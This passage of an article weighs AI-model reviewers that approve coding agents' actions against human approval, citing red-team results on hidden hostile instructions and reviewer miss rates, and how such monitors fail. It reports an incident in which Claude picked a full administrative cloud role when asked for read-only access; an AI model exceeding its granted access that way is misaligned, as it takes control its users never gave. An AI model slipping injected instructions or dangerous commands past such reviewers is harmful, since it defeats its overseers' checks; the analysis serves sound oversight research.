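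The reviewer can also catch errors that a hurried person might miss. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The action was related to the task, so someone skimming the permission prompt could easily have approved it.

Outside commentators largely accept the comparison with tired users. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, thezvi writes that auto mode is not entirely safe but is much safer than bypass mode, and that many people were already clicking yes without thinking. Willison also thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

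In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it mainly suited people who would otherwise skip permissions. Five months later it became the default for everyone on the affected plans who had not chosen a mode, which must include some careful reviewers. A user who catches more than 83% of overeager actions would do better than the model reviewer did in the March test, but if Anthropic's testers are typical, few people catch that many.

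### Doubts about the tests

Most of the figures come from the companies that sell the agents. Willison points out that the reviewer missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files. He would rather limit what an agent can reach, so a wrong approval does little harm.

Two outside organisations tested the reviewer, but Anthropic arranged both tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Part of the final test used cases Anthropic had never seen, so memorising the examples doesn't fully explain the improvement.

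Trajectory Labs tested hidden hostile instructions and recorded no successes in 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The Claude result is weak evidence about Claude Code's reviewer, because the attacks succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. If that figure covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which leaves almost nothing for a reviewer to prevent. Codex's reviewer lowered the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

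OpenAI's own safety tests are mostly synthetic as well. Its reviewer stopped 90.3% of constructed overeager actions, while Anthropic's stopped 83% of real ones, but constructed cases may be easier to recognise. Trębacz and colleagues say the system doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Shared mistakes and missing objections

A model that reviews commands for every customer may make the same mistake for all of them, while people's mistakes vary. Suppose agents propose the same dangerous command to 100 developers, and the reviewer tends to approve it. Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of such commands, so in Manual mode about five of the developers would refuse, and the agent's maker would have those denials to investigate. With the model reviewing, the command might run 100 times with no refusals in the log. The model's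 answers probably vary somewhat with the rest of the session, but Anthropic hasn't published how much.

A mistake in the reviewing model is also easier to repair than the habits of a million users, because the company can correct the model for all customers at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's attacks. But the company first has to find the mistake, which is difficult without users' refusals.

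Users can still correct the reviewer, but only when it blocks an action. Claude Code lists blocked actions, and the user can mark one for another attempt. Codex lets a user approve one retry of a blocked action, and the reviewer checks the retry too. OpenAI monitors these overrides, among other measures. Overrides are valuable because a person has looked at a specific action and said they wanted it.

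But overrides reveal only false alarms. In the worked example, users could see and override the reviewer's blocks on the 40 harmless actions, while the two or so dangerous actions it approved would run without anyone being asked. A company that adjusted its reviewer mainly in response to overrides would keep making it more lenient. To check the approvals, it would have to sample them for people to judge afterwards, or look for complaints and interruptions in the sessions.

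Auto mode may reduce those too. It encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, and users often notice from a question that the agent has misunderstood the task. A user who runs several sessions in parallel, as Zhou usually does, may not see the mistake until the work is finished.
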